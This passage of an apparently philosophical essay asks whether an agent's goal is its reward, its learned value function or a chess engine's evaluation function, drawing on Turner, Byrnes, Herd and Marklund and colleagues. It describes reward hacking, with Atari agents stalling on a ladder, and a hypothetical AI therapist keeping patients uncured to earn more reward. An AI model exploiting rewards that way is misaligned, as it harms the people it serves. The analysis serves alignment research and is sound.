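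In one of their simulations, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. The agent learns by Q-learning. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and this one produced the fittest agents:

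| Agent's condition | Fitness gained per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward function penalises thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. Performance depended heavily on the size of the penalty, and peaked when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being only hungry. Agents with too strong an aversion to thirst drank so much that they neglected to eat. A reward function that only rewarded agents for not being hungry did very poorly.

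For whatever selects the reward function, then, water is a means to fitness and the reward for water is a tool. This undermines the first premise, because fitness, not the reward function, defines success here. But it leaves open what the agent wants. The agent doesn't represent fitness or treat avoiding thirst as a step towards it. It is like Mill's miser, for whom money is an end however he came to love it.

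### Turner's argument that reward only shapes the agent

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued against treating reward as a goal, even in artificial agents whose designers chose the reward carefully. Turner claims that trained agents will not, in general, adopt reward as their primary goal, and that reward should not be read as a measure of how good an outcome is. The argument is mainly about agents that learn a policy directly, without a world model.

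Such an agent receives its reward after it acts, and the learning algorithm uses the reward to strengthen whatever computations led to the action. The agent doesn't choose the action by looking up its reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is presumably processing rubbish and bins then, so training strengthens the computations it uses to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. Later the robot learns that the button causes this strengthening. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to tidy, so a robot that cares about tidying has reason not to press it.

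Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object in sight, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, yet people use contraception. Turner also rejects the appeal to theorems that guarantee that some algorithms eventually learn the policy with the highest return, because these theorems assume that the agent tries every action in every state, which would soon destroy a real agent.

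The argument shows that an agent won't necessarily want reward, but not that it's unlikely to. Whether it does depends on what it was already computing when the reward arrived. Turner has since conceded that before reinforcement learning begins, a language model may already be able to think about reward because of all the text it was trained on, and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen those thoughts. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained agents pursue something other than reward.

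Planners are the clearest exception. An agent that predicts the reward of each course of action and takes the one with the highest prediction does pursue reward, or at least what its reward model assigns. Something similar happens when engineers have a language model write several answers and return the one that a reward model scores highest. The language model itself may not aim for a high score, but the whole system selects for one, and a different reward model would change the selection at once. Turner accepts that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, would maximise its reward signal, but doubts that real trained systems resemble it.

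Critics add that a learning method without planning can produce a network that responds to reward as it acts. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a network without memory learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left even if the reward moves to the right lever after training. A network that has memory and receives its past rewards as input can learn during training to switch levers after a few failures, so it can adapt to the change without further training. Reward guides this network's behaviour, but perhaps only as evidence about which lever to pull. An agent whose only goal was to follow a simple rule, such as "change levers after five failures", would behave the same way.

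Turner's claim that reward doesn't express how good outcomes are is harder to accept as it stands. Reward can express how good the designer thinks outcomes are, as Bowling and colleagues prove for preferences that satisfy their axioms. Turner does show that a designer's ranking doesn't become the agent's merely because training uses it.

### Update signals, targets and measures of success

The dispute arises partly because people give reward two roles. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a May 2026 talk, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the puzzle of reward. In humans, reward is supposed to supply the signals that update our values, so it should be simple enough to be innate. It is also supposed to be what we are ultimately trying to get.

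De Font-Reaulx thinks each of the two usual answers does only one of these jobs. If rewards are innate signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury, they can drive learning, but then science and love are merely ways of setting off the signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. If rewards are instead the achievement of goals we have acquired, such as proving a famous conjecture, they are plausible things to aim at. But acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning already needs something to aim at. He thinks Juechems and Summerfield's theory has this problem.

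His own solution separates the two jobs. The reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares it to sight, where a signal from the retina is evidence about distance but is not distance itself. An agent like this has no reason to press the button, since that would only mislead it, as an optical illusion does. It can also correct its values by thinking. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, without tasting it.

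In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ determines how much basic value each step has, and each reward is a noisy observation of that value. Temporal-difference learning still converges to the right values if the rewards are correct on average, but not if they are systematically wrong, for example if basic value depends on healthy eating but the reward responds to sugar.

If this is right, reward is part of the agent's evidence and can't be its utility function. The drawback is that basic value is hard to specify. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role, as a quantity that regulates motivation, and says it need not correspond to anything in the world, since someone could maximise holiness even if nothing is holy. This answers the objection that he believes in objective values, but it doesn't explain why θ has one value rather than another for a particular person. Trying to explain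 that may lead to the same regress he finds in the goal-based view.

Distinguishing target states from success metrics removes much of the disagreement about Turner's argument. A *target state* is a state of the world that the agent acts to bring about, such as being in the Cheese room. A *success metric* is the quantity by which the agent judges how good such states are, such as the 10. Eating cheese is a terminal target state, and walking down the Left passage is an instrumental one. Turner has a strong case that reward is not usually a target state. But an agent that never stops learning still seems to need a success metric, because it has to weigh going back to the cheese against checking whether the water has improved. An agent that has stopped learning can pursue its target states without one.

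Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, goes further and lets the agent choose its own targets. It picks a goal state, gives itself a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere, and learns how to reach it. It chooses among goals by a higher-level objective that depends on its own condition, which Gershman calls a subjective function. His main example is expected prediction error, the amount by which the agent will do better than it now estimates:

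U = V − V̂

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal and V̂ is the agent's current estimate. Suppose the agent in the maze makes cheese its goal. Under a policy that reaches the cheese, the true value at Start is 0.81. While its estimate is still 0, U is 0.81 and the goal attracts it. Once it has learned the correct value, U is 0, so it loses interest and looks for something else. Gershman connects this with evidence that people quickly get used to good things, and notes that such an agent gains little by deceiving itself. If it made every state rewarding, nothing could exceed its expectations.

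The reward function of Gershman's agent is a temporary choice that serves a higher-level objective, U. U changes whenever the agent learns, so it isn't a fixed ranking of outcomes either. Only the rule for computing it stays constant. Gershman points out that one can always rewrite such an agent as an ordinary one by including its internal condition in the state. The reward hypothesis can then accommodate the agent, but the reward function then depends on what the agent expects as well as what happens in the world.

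### What the four tests show

The reward function does well on the belief test if it scores outcomes such as cheese rather than rooms, because a room's reward depends partly on facts about what the room contains. If de Font-Reaulx is right about people, our reward signals are evidence from the start, so scoring only outcomes would not remove the problem for us.

The control test gives different results for different agents. As in the spoiled cheese example, changing the reward redirects a planner at once, but it redirects an agent with cached values only after the agent relearns them. Changing the reward never redirects an agent whose policy no longer changes.

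The result of the revision test depends on what the agent is maximising. A planner that evaluates futures by its present reward function has the same reason to keep that function as the paperclip machine has to keep its goal. A planner that maximises the number it receives, whatever produces that number, would replace its reward function with one that returned a million in every room. Its goal is to receive a large number, and the reward function is only its current means of getting one. Gershman's agent also gives up its reward functions, one after another.

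Most learners fail the ownership test. Unless the agent is a planner, its reward function may exist only in a game's code or in the designer's plans. In animals, the source of reward is inside the body but arguably outside the part that makes choices.

The argument leaves out the step from what defines an agent's success to what the agent wants. That step therefore holds for a planner that contains its reward function and cares about the states the function scores. If an agent has only received rewards, the reward function describes its training or its designer's wishes, and if some part of the agent is its goal, the agent must have learned that part.

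## The learned value function as the goal

The value function is the most obvious thing a reinforcement learner learns. Whoever chose the rewards, the value estimates are inside the agent, and they determine what it does if it acts by comparing stored values. When the cheese in the maze spoiled, the agent with cached values kept walking to it because it had stored a value of 8.1 for turning left. The new reward didn't affect its choices until learning had updated that value. If a goal is whatever steers an agent's choices, the stored value fits that definition better than the reward does.

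The field's vocabulary also fits the view that the learned value function is the goal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls a state's value its "goodness" and explains that the value function lets an agent reason about how desirable a state is.

### Human values as a value function

Several researchers have proposed that human values are a value function in roughly this sense. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) presents one version, aiming for a definition precise enough for an AI system to learn what people value. The usual candidate is a utility function inferred from people's choices, but Sotala thinks it leaves out too much. In one experiment, children are shown a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and receive the treats on the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, although they understand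 the rule. A utility function fitted to their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats.

Sotala suggests instead that human values are "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards", and that people come to value those situations for their own sake. The brain may store a concept's value as the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to it. These feelings spread much as values do in temporal-difference learning. Someone who is afraid of snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, then grows anxious about occasions where a friend might suggest the zoo, and then about whatever leads to them. People can want things without liking them, and Sotala tentatively leaves such wants out of the definition of values.

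Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* makes the identification more literal. Many reinforcement learners have an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which estimates values and uses them to train the actor. Herd argues that the brain has a critic too, involving the dopamine system, and that a person's values are this critic's estimates of future reward. Most of the good evidence comes from animals waiting a few seconds for food. For instance, a light that is followed by food half the time triggers roughly half as much dopamine as one that always is. Herd extrapolates from this to concepts as abstract as freedom. On this view, a programmer's wish to finish a piece of code and love of freedom may lie on one continuum, differing in how much value the critic assigns them and in which contexts.

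Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, has described the value function as acting as a utility function, which reward occasionally edits from outside. The agent judges its plans by its current value function. If things go badly, the edit lowers the value of whatever was motivating the agent. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes this editing from ordinary learning about the world. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change what a person wants, but trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. Byrnes has never smoked, for fear of becoming addicted. He might well find cigarettes rewarding, but his present desires keep him from trying them, so he never gets the reward that would change those desires.

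Byrnes also used to argue that the brain does not fundamentally distinguish between final and instrumental preferences. In his example, he at first took out his phone only to check Twitter, but later found himself reaching for it without knowing why. He concluded that his brain now valued the reaching in the same way as anything else. He withdrew the argument in January 2026, describing what he had written as wrong, confused or redundant. Herd similarly claims that when AI systems choose their own subgoals, nothing clearly separates those subgoals from their final goals, and considers such systems terrifyingly dangerous for that reason.

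### What a value depends on

A state's value changes whenever the layout of the maze does, as it did when the Left passage was rerouted. It also depends on how the agent behaves later, because the definition assumes that the agent follows a particular policy from that state onward.

Suppose the Left passage has two doors, one to the cheese and one to an electric shock with a reward of −30. An agent that always opens the right door can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the passage. An agent that opens the wrong door one time in five can expect only

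0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30)) = 1.8

Two standard learning methods give this passage different values. Q-learning moves each estimate toward the value of the best next action, as if the agent would never open the wrong door again. SARSA, as Aronowitz explains, uses the action the agent actually chooses. Suppose both learners sometimes try doors at random, and so open the wrong one a fifth of the time. The Q-learner will give the passage a value of 9 and turn left at Start. The SARSA learner will give it 1.8, less than the 3.6 for the Right passage, and turn right. Both receive the same rewards in the same maze. It's more natural to say that the SARSA learner allows for its own mistakes than that the two have different goals, as anyone who identifies the goal with the value function has to say.

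The brain's critic also seems to depend on the past. Herd notes that an animal responds strongly to four food pellets if it has never had more than four, but only about four-tenths as strongly if it has recently had ten. Herd infers that people aren't maximising any single quantity, which is a difficulty for a theory that treats the critic as a utility function.

These objections have less force against Byrnes, whose value function rates the agent's whole thought of a plan, including what it expects the plan to lead to, rather than individual rooms. If the agent likes the idea of eating cheese and learns that the passage no longer leads to it, it changes its plan and still likes cheese as much as before. But this value function is closer to a learned reward function than to the V of the Bellman equation. It has to become more like V whenever the agent rates a means highly without thinking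 of the end, as with the phone.

### Treating a forecast as an end

A value function assigns a means nearly as much value as the end it leads to. This does no harm as long as the agent uses values to guide it towards reward. Marklund and colleagues show what happens when the agent maximises the values themselves, using an example with three states: a common state, an unpleasant means and a rewarding end. The agent can choose to move or stay at each step. Moving from the common state succeeds only with probability ε, whereas moving from the means always leads to the end, which has a reward of M.

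With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full cycle lasts 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19. That is about 0.19 per step, the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, for an agent that goes to the means and stays there.

There is no discount factor here, so the value of a state is how much more total reward the agent can expect from that state onward than it would get at the long-run average rate. Only differences between values matter, so we can set the value of the common state to 0. The value of the end is its reward, minus the average reward for one step, plus the value of the common state, which gives 20 − 0.2 + 0 = 19.8. The value of the means is −1 − 0.2 + 19.8 = 18.6. The table compares three things an agent might maximise.

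| | True reward | Value | 90% reward, 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| End | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |
| Average per step from repeating the cycle | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Average per step from staying at the means | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |

An agent that receives the value as its reward gets 18.6 for every step it spends at the means. Moving on would bring 19.8 once, followed by about a hundred steps with no reward. So the agent stays for ever, and its true reward is −1 per step. The 18.6 was correct as a prediction because it included the 20 at the end. Giving it as a reward at every step repeatedly counts that 20, which the agent never receives because it stays at the means.

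An agent that treats these values only as forecasts, and uses them to choose actions, follows the best policy. At the means, it can stay in a state worth 18.6 or move to one worth 19.8, so it moves. An agent that treats the same values as ends follows the worst policy, and makes Yudkowsky's type error by putting expected utility in the place of utility.

### How little value it takes

The last column of the table is an example of what Marklund and colleagues call *conflation*. A substitute reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if

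c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V

for some positive number c, some number k and some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Multiplying every reward by c or adding k to all of them doesn't change which policy is best, so the definition ignores such differences. What remains is β, the degree of conflation, which is 0.1 in the table and would be 1 for pure value. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the agent stays at the means as soon as β exceeds about 0.06.

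By their first theorem, any fixed degree of conflation above 0 is enough to keep the agent at the means if M is large enough and ε small enough. This is because the value of the means grows almost as fast as M, and the agent can collect its share of that value at every step, whereas it can reach the end only about once every 1/ε steps. The proof assumes that M is greater than 9/β² and ε is less than β/3. For β = 0.1, this requires an end reward above 900, but the table shows that 20 can be enough.

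In the second theorem, a common method of learning rewards from people's choices recovers value instead. In the proof, Marklund and colleagues score each stretch of behaviour by adding the value of the state where it stops to the sum of its rewards. The larger the difference in score between two stretches, the more reliably people choose the higher-scoring one. The learning method leaves the value of the final state out of the score.

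When people compare two single steps from the same state, both scores include that state's reward, so it cancels, and their choices depend only on the difference in value between the two states they could enter. The method can only attribute those choices to a difference in reward. In the maze, it would give the Left passage a higher reward than the Right passage, although both are empty. If the comparisons link all the states and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer stretches, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value.

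The third theorem puts these results together. If people value states correctly and the reward function comes from choices between single steps, an agent that maximises it in the three-state environment earns −1 per step whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

For ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.01. The end has to be worth more than 1 just to make up for passing through the means. So when people want the agent to reach the end, specifying what they want this way almost always ensures that it never gets there.

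According to the second theorem, people's choices reveal value more directly than they reveal reward, but this doesn't show that values are goals. The people in the theorem also have a reward function, and an agent that adopts their values as its own goals does what they like least.

### Outside the three states

The first and third theorems concern one small environment. Marklund and colleagues' definition also requires the learned reward function to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. They doubt that a real one would be, though they expect anticipated rewards to influence it heavily. They leave a general theorem for future work.

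Their real examples come from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained agents to play Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and getting the key ends the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a different fault, a reward for almost catching him.

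Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to treat the first minute as rewarding might keep asking for only one minute, especially since a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward. They accept that a company would notice and fix this problem, but they worry that another would take its place. Such examples make the mechanism believable but don't show how common it is.

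Foresight in a reward function isn't always harmful, either. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. At the means, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has one of about −1.2. An agent that maximises its total advantage therefore moves on, even though its rewards contain predictions about the future. Bradley Knox and others noted in a 2024 paper, cited by Marklund and colleagues, that using the exact advantage function as the reward preserves the best policies, but their agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

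### Mistaken, or after something else?

The agent at the top of the ladder seems to overrate the ladder. It might be wrong about what the ladder leads to, or it might want to be there. In this example we can tell that it wants to be there, because the substitute reward function rewarded it on the top rung. A critic can also overrate a state that brings no reward of any kind, and then it's harder to say which description is right.

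Temporal-difference learning treats each value as an estimate of future reward and corrects it when the reward doesn't come, so while the agent is learning, an inflated value is an error by the standard of the learning rule. If learning stops, the inflated value remains and continues to steer the agent. Byrnes classifies motivations that go wrong for lack of further updates as goal misgeneralisation, so a value that was an error during learning can become part of a misgeneralised goal afterwards.

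To test whether an agent wants the Left passage for itself or only as a means to the cheese, suppose a builder opens a door from Start straight to the cheese. An agent that wants the passage only for the cheese will use the door, while one that wants the passage itself will keep turning left. An agent with cached values has no value stored for the door, so at first it will turn left in either case. But if it tries the door often enough, it will learn an action value of 9 for the door, which is higher than the 8.1 for turning left, and it will stop using the passage. This suggests that it valued the passage as a means all along.

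Whether an agent lets reward correct its values is also evidence about its goal. Byrnes imagines a man who has spent years leading a nuclear disarmament project and is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. If his values were estimates of his own future reward, he should conclude that he had underrated the drug and take it. He refuses because he judges the offer by what he wants now. Byrnes considers such a refusal a strong default for capable agents, but not inevitable, since people are often glad that their desires have changed over the years.

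A reader of *Human preferences as RL critic values* objected with a similar case. Heroin would greatly excite the reader's reward system, but the reader doesn't want it, so a person's preferences can't be whatever excites the critic. Herd replied that the critic's estimate already includes the stealing and squalor that would follow. The reader then attributed the aversion to the actor, which a lifetime of training had shaped, and predicted that one dose would change the critic's estimate. Herd agreed that the actor controls much of what people do, but said the critic trained it and also rates the outcomes people imagine when they think ahead.

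Herd's reply answers the objection, because the proposal concerns the critic's current estimate, which can differ from the one it would make after a dose. But the aversion to heroin then becomes partly a prediction. Anyone whose aversion rested only on the squalor would lose it if they learned that a new form of the drug had no bad effects.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, give a third description, in which overrating a state is a mistake about oneself. They point out that people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, which sounds like correcting a belief. They therefore treat value estimates as beliefs about one's own values, and reward as evidence about those values. In their example, a diner enjoys a dish called escamoles and starts to value it. The diner then hears that escamoles are ant larvae,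 feels disgusted and values the dish less. After learning that the dish is healthy, the diner values it more again, with no new feeling of reward. Finally, the diner reflects that insects disgust people regardless of their values, and discounts the disgust as poor evidence.

This fits how people talk about their tastes, and it explains why someone might overrule a reward, which a plain temporal-difference learner can't do. It is less clear what makes such a belief true. The sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compares values to a fictional character. People can have beliefs about Harry Potter although they see him only on a page or a screen, just as they see their own values only through reward signals. But beliefs about Harry Potter can be checked against a text. If two people received the same rewards and explained them away differently, it's hard to see what would make one of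 them right about what they value.

### When means become ends

Defenders of the value function can reply that people do come to want things for their own sake that they first wanted only as means. Mill's miser is one example, and Sotala builds the idea into the definition of human values. If people get most of their ends this way, the complaint that value functions give means the value that belongs to ends is much weaker.

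But temporal-difference learning predicts the opposite in the long run. Suppose the Left passage stops leading to the cheese and ends in an empty room. With a step size of 0.5, its value halves on each visit, from 9 to 4.5 to 2.25, and approaches zero. The passage had value only because it led to the cheese. A miser's love of money, by contrast, grows while the money buys nothing. If his critic kept learning from the old rewards, that love would gradually fade.

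So a means needs something more to become an end. It may become rewarding in its own right. Herd reports the neuroscientist Read Montague's view that people can make almost anything a source of reward, and that this is the human superpower. If so, the miser's reward function has changed, and his value function has changed only as a result.

Another possibility is that part of the learned evaluation stops updating. Byrnes suggests that people learn compassion in the presence of others, and that when nobody is there, the brain keeps using what it has learned without revising it. He imagines being offered a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for the destruction of a planet of happy aliens whom nobody will ever meet. He would refuse, although no alien could ever reward or punish him. This is a hypothesis about the brain, but it describes how an evaluation learned from reward could outlast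 the reward.

The reply therefore works for some of what an agent has learned to value, but not for the whole value function. The person who avoids any occasion where a friend might mention the zoo has a strong learned aversion to those occasions. It would be odd to call avoiding them one of that person's ends, because curing the fear of snakes would presumably make the aversion pointless.

### The value function on the four tests

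The value function passes the ownership test in any agent that has one, while most reward functions fail it. It also passes the control test in an agent that chooses by comparing stored values. If someone raised the entry for turning right from 3.24 to 9, the agent would turn right at once. If an actor makes the choices, changing the critic affects behavior only through further training, unless the agent also uses the critic to judge its plans. Herd hopes to control AI systems through the critic. Engineers would prompt a system to think about human flourishing and then set the value of whatever concepts were active to the maximum.

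The textbook value function fails the belief test because the correct value of the Left passage changes when the agent learns that the passage leads somewhere else, or that it will keep opening the wrong door. A cached value may stay the same for a while, but only because the agent cannot use the new information until it has walked the new route. Byrnes's version passes to the extent that it rates imagined outcomes while a separate world model makes the predictions.

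The result of the revision test depends on what else the agent has to judge by. A planner with its own reward function would readily replace an inaccurate value estimate, so for that agent values are only tools. An agent that judges every change by its present evaluations, like the disarmament campaigner, would try to keep them. But even the campaigner would want to know if one of his treaties was making war more likely, and would stop valuing that treaty once he did. He would protect his desire to prevent nuclear war, but a textbook value function doesn't represent such a desire separately from its value estimates.

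## The chess engine's evaluation function

A textbook value function mixes what the agent wants with what it predicts. Chess engines keep the two more separate. One part of an engine assigns *terminal scores* to finished games, for example 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Another part, the *evaluation function*, scores positions in unfinished games. People sometimes call the evaluation function the engine's utility function, and it does decide most of the engine's moves.

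### How an engine chooses a move

With unlimited time, an engine could follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and work backwards to value each position. On the engine's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position the engine can move to. On the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the worst position for the engine that the opponent can move to, because a good opponent will choose that one. Programmers call this procedure *minimax*.

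Chess has far too many continuations for an engine to follow them all to the end of the game, so it looks only a certain number of moves ahead, called its search depth, counting each player's turn as one move. Helmert (2026), in *G3. Board Games*, defines an evaluation function as a rule that assigns a number to every position. At the depth limit, the engine uses the position's number to estimate its utility, as if the game had ended there. If the game really has ended, the engine uses the terminal score instead.

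The mathematician Claude Shannon proposed an evaluation function for chess in 1949 and published it in 1950. Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* gives it as

f = 200(K − K′) + 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) − 0.5(D − D′ + S − S′ + I − I′) + 0.1(M − M′) + …

K, Q, R, B, N and P count the engine's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count its doubled, blocked and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M counts its legal moves. The primed letters count the same things for the opponent. An engine that is a knight ahead and a pawn behind, with one more isolated pawn than its opponent and five more legal moves, scores 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, the same as being two pawns ahead.

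The king is worth 200 and all the other pieces a player starts with add up to 39, so no amount of captured material makes up for a lost king. Shannon's sum therefore contains a rough version of the terminal score.

### A queen that costs the game

Suppose an engine has a rook that guards its king and could also capture the opponent's queen. The two sides are otherwise level. A win scores 1000 and a loss scores −1000, so that no evaluation of an unfinished game can outweigh either result.

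| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Score at depth 2 | Score at depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the queen | Give check | 9 | −1000 |
| Take the queen | Push a pawn | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Keep the rook at home | Retreat the queen | 0 | 0.3 |
| Keep the rook at home | Attack a bishop | 0.5 | 0.4 |

At depth 2, the engine looks at its own move and the opponent's reply. Assuming the opponent's better reply to each move, taking the queen scores 9 and the quiet move scores 0, so the engine takes the queen. At depth 4, it finds that it has only two legal answers to the check and that the opponent can give checkmate after either. Taking the queen now scores −1000 and keeping the rook at home scores 0.3, so the engine keeps the rook at home.

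The evaluation function and the terminal scores were the same in both searches. It's much simpler to say that the engine was trying to win throughout and that 9 was a bad estimate than to say that its goal was a high evaluation. On the second account, its goal changed from a high evaluation two moves ahead to a high evaluation four moves ahead. Helmert describes a common technique, iterative deepening, in which an engine searches to greater and greater depths until its time runs out. If a high evaluation were the goal, such an engine would change its goal several times while choosing a single move, and a faster processor would give it a different final goal.

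The deeper search found the checkmate by working out what the engine's rules already implied. Decision theory usually assumes that agents recognize everything their beliefs imply, and such an agent wouldn't need an evaluation function.

Searching deeper doesn't always help straight away. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes positions in which the losing side can keep giving checks and making threats that demand an answer. A search that stops before these delaying moves run out will miss the loss. Many engines therefore search some lines further than others, for example by continuing after a capture.

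### Where the numbers come from

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, had a hand-written evaluation function. According to Campbell and colleagues, the version that lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 recognised about 6,400 features of a position. The team decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the 1997 rematch on the evaluation function. The new one had over 8,000 features, including ones for king safety, trapped pieces and pawn structure. The team added some of them because of specific problems in the 1996 games.

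The belief test gives a clear result here. As the engineers learned which positions tend to lead to wins, they changed the evaluation function but not the definition of a win.

Today's strongest engine, Stockfish, evaluates positions with a neural network. Stockfish 12 introduced neural network evaluation, and typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version. Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation. For version 19, the Stockfish team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, after rescoring all of them with a strong network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

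The network's training target can combine two things. Sobczyk (2022), in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, explains that a setting called lambda determines how much the network learns from an engine's score for a position and how much from the result of the game. The training code in *lightning module* first converts the score into an expected result, then blends the two:

target = λ · (expected result) + (1 − λ) · (actual result)

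If λ, the weight on the other engine's score, is 0.75, the score implies an expected result of 0.7, and the player went on to lose, the target is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.525. With λ at 1, the network learns only to predict the other engine's score. Since Leela's network itself predicts results, Stockfish's evaluation is then an estimate of Leela's estimate of the result. Stockfish's scale is now based on results too. A score of 1.0 used to mean an advantage of one pawn, but the Stockfish FAQ now defines it as a 50% chance of winning.

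AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. Leela is an open-source recreation of it, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method works. The network has a policy output, which predicts the moves a search would choose, and a value output, which predicts the result of the game. The value output learns only from results, so no one programs in that a queen is worth more than a pawn. It is a value function in the sense of the Bellman equation, with a reward only at the end of the game and no discounting. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, AlphaZero measures value as the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw, so a position with a 50% chance of a win and a 40% chance of a draw is worth 0.7.

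The Buffalo notes also point out that a chess program can transform its evaluations in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. Minimax only compares scores, so cubing them all would not change any move it chooses. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, averages the values it finds along the lines it explores, so cubing could change its choice. An even mixture of 0 and 10 averages 5, which is less than 6, but after cubing it averages 500, which is more than 216, the cube of 6. A minimax engine's evaluation therefore only needs to put positions in the right order, and can be a good guide without being the probability of anything.

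### Is the evaluation function only an estimate?

The argument that the evaluation function is not the engine's goal has four premises:

1. The evaluation function stands in for the terminal scores. Wherever the search reaches the end of a game, the terminal score replaces it.
2. The deeper the search, the less the evaluation function matters. If the search reached the end of every line, it wouldn't matter at all.
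3. An evaluation can be wrong, and what makes it wrong is how the game would turn out.
4. More calculation does not correct an agent's goal or make it redundant.

The argument depends mainly on the limiting case in the second premise. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, if we could see to the end of the game in every line, only the values −1, 0 and 1 would remain. Noughts and crosses is small enough for a computer to do this. If a programmer added an evaluation function that gives 50 points for holding the centre square, the program would play exactly as before, because its search would always reach the end of the game and never use the function.

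Chess engines can't search from the opening position to the end of the game. A three-minute search by Deep Blue reached an average depth of 12.2 moves, about six for each side, and a game can easily last eighty. In most of its searches, nearly all the scores came from the evaluation function. Swapping the terminal scores for a win and a loss would not have affected Deep Blue's opening play, but changing the value of a bishop would have. So for much of the game, the evaluation function does better on the control test than the terminal scores do.

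A defender of the argument can reply that the second premise is about what the program would do with more time, and that every engine starts doing this as its search begins to reach the end of the game. This reply works only if the program has terminal scores. Suppose its programmers left them out, removed the king's 200 from Shannon's sum and ended every game after forty moves. The first premise would be false of this engine, because its evaluation function would not be a substitute for anything. Even if its programmers meant the sum as an estimate of the chances of winning, the engine would just collect pieces, and a deeper search would make it better at this.

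An evaluation function can also reward something that has nothing to do with winning. Suppose a programmer adds 5 points for having a knight in a corner, where knights are usually weak. An ordinary engine will now give up four pawns to get a knight there, but it will move the knight away as soon as its search finds that this is needed to prevent checkmate. It behaves like someone who superstitiously believes that corner knights bring wins. If we add the same bonus to the engine that has no terminal scores, corner knights become part of what it pursues, and no game result could show that it was mistaken. The same line of code can therefore be an error in one engine and part of the goal in another. AlphaZero's method would remove such a bonus from its value output during training, because the game results wouldn't support it.

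Losing chess separates the evaluation function from the terminal scores more clearly. In this variant, captures are compulsory, the king is an ordinary piece, and a player wins by losing everything. If a programmer adapts an ordinary engine to losing chess by changing only the terminal scores, it will hold on to its pieces for most of the game. With one pawn left against a queen, it will rate its position at 1 − 9 = −8, although it needs to lose only that pawn to win. Once the end of the game is within its search depth, it will start giving pieces away. If the programmer instead reverses the evaluation function and keeps the terminal scores of ordinary chess, the engine will give away its pieces early on and then try not to run out of them.

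Both engines play badly, but as the search deepens, the first gets better at losing chess while the second gets worse at it. With a complete search, the first would play losing chess perfectly. This is good evidence that the terminal scores define an engine's goal, even when the evaluation function decides most of its moves.

Terminal scores also contain facts, however. "Losing all your pieces scores 1" combines the rule that losing all your pieces counts as winning with the claim that winning is worth 1, much as the reward for the Cheese room combined the presence of cheese with its worth. The programmer who adds this rule has given the engine only a new fact if its goal is to win whatever game it is playing, but a different goal if its goal was checkmate.

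### Strong play without search

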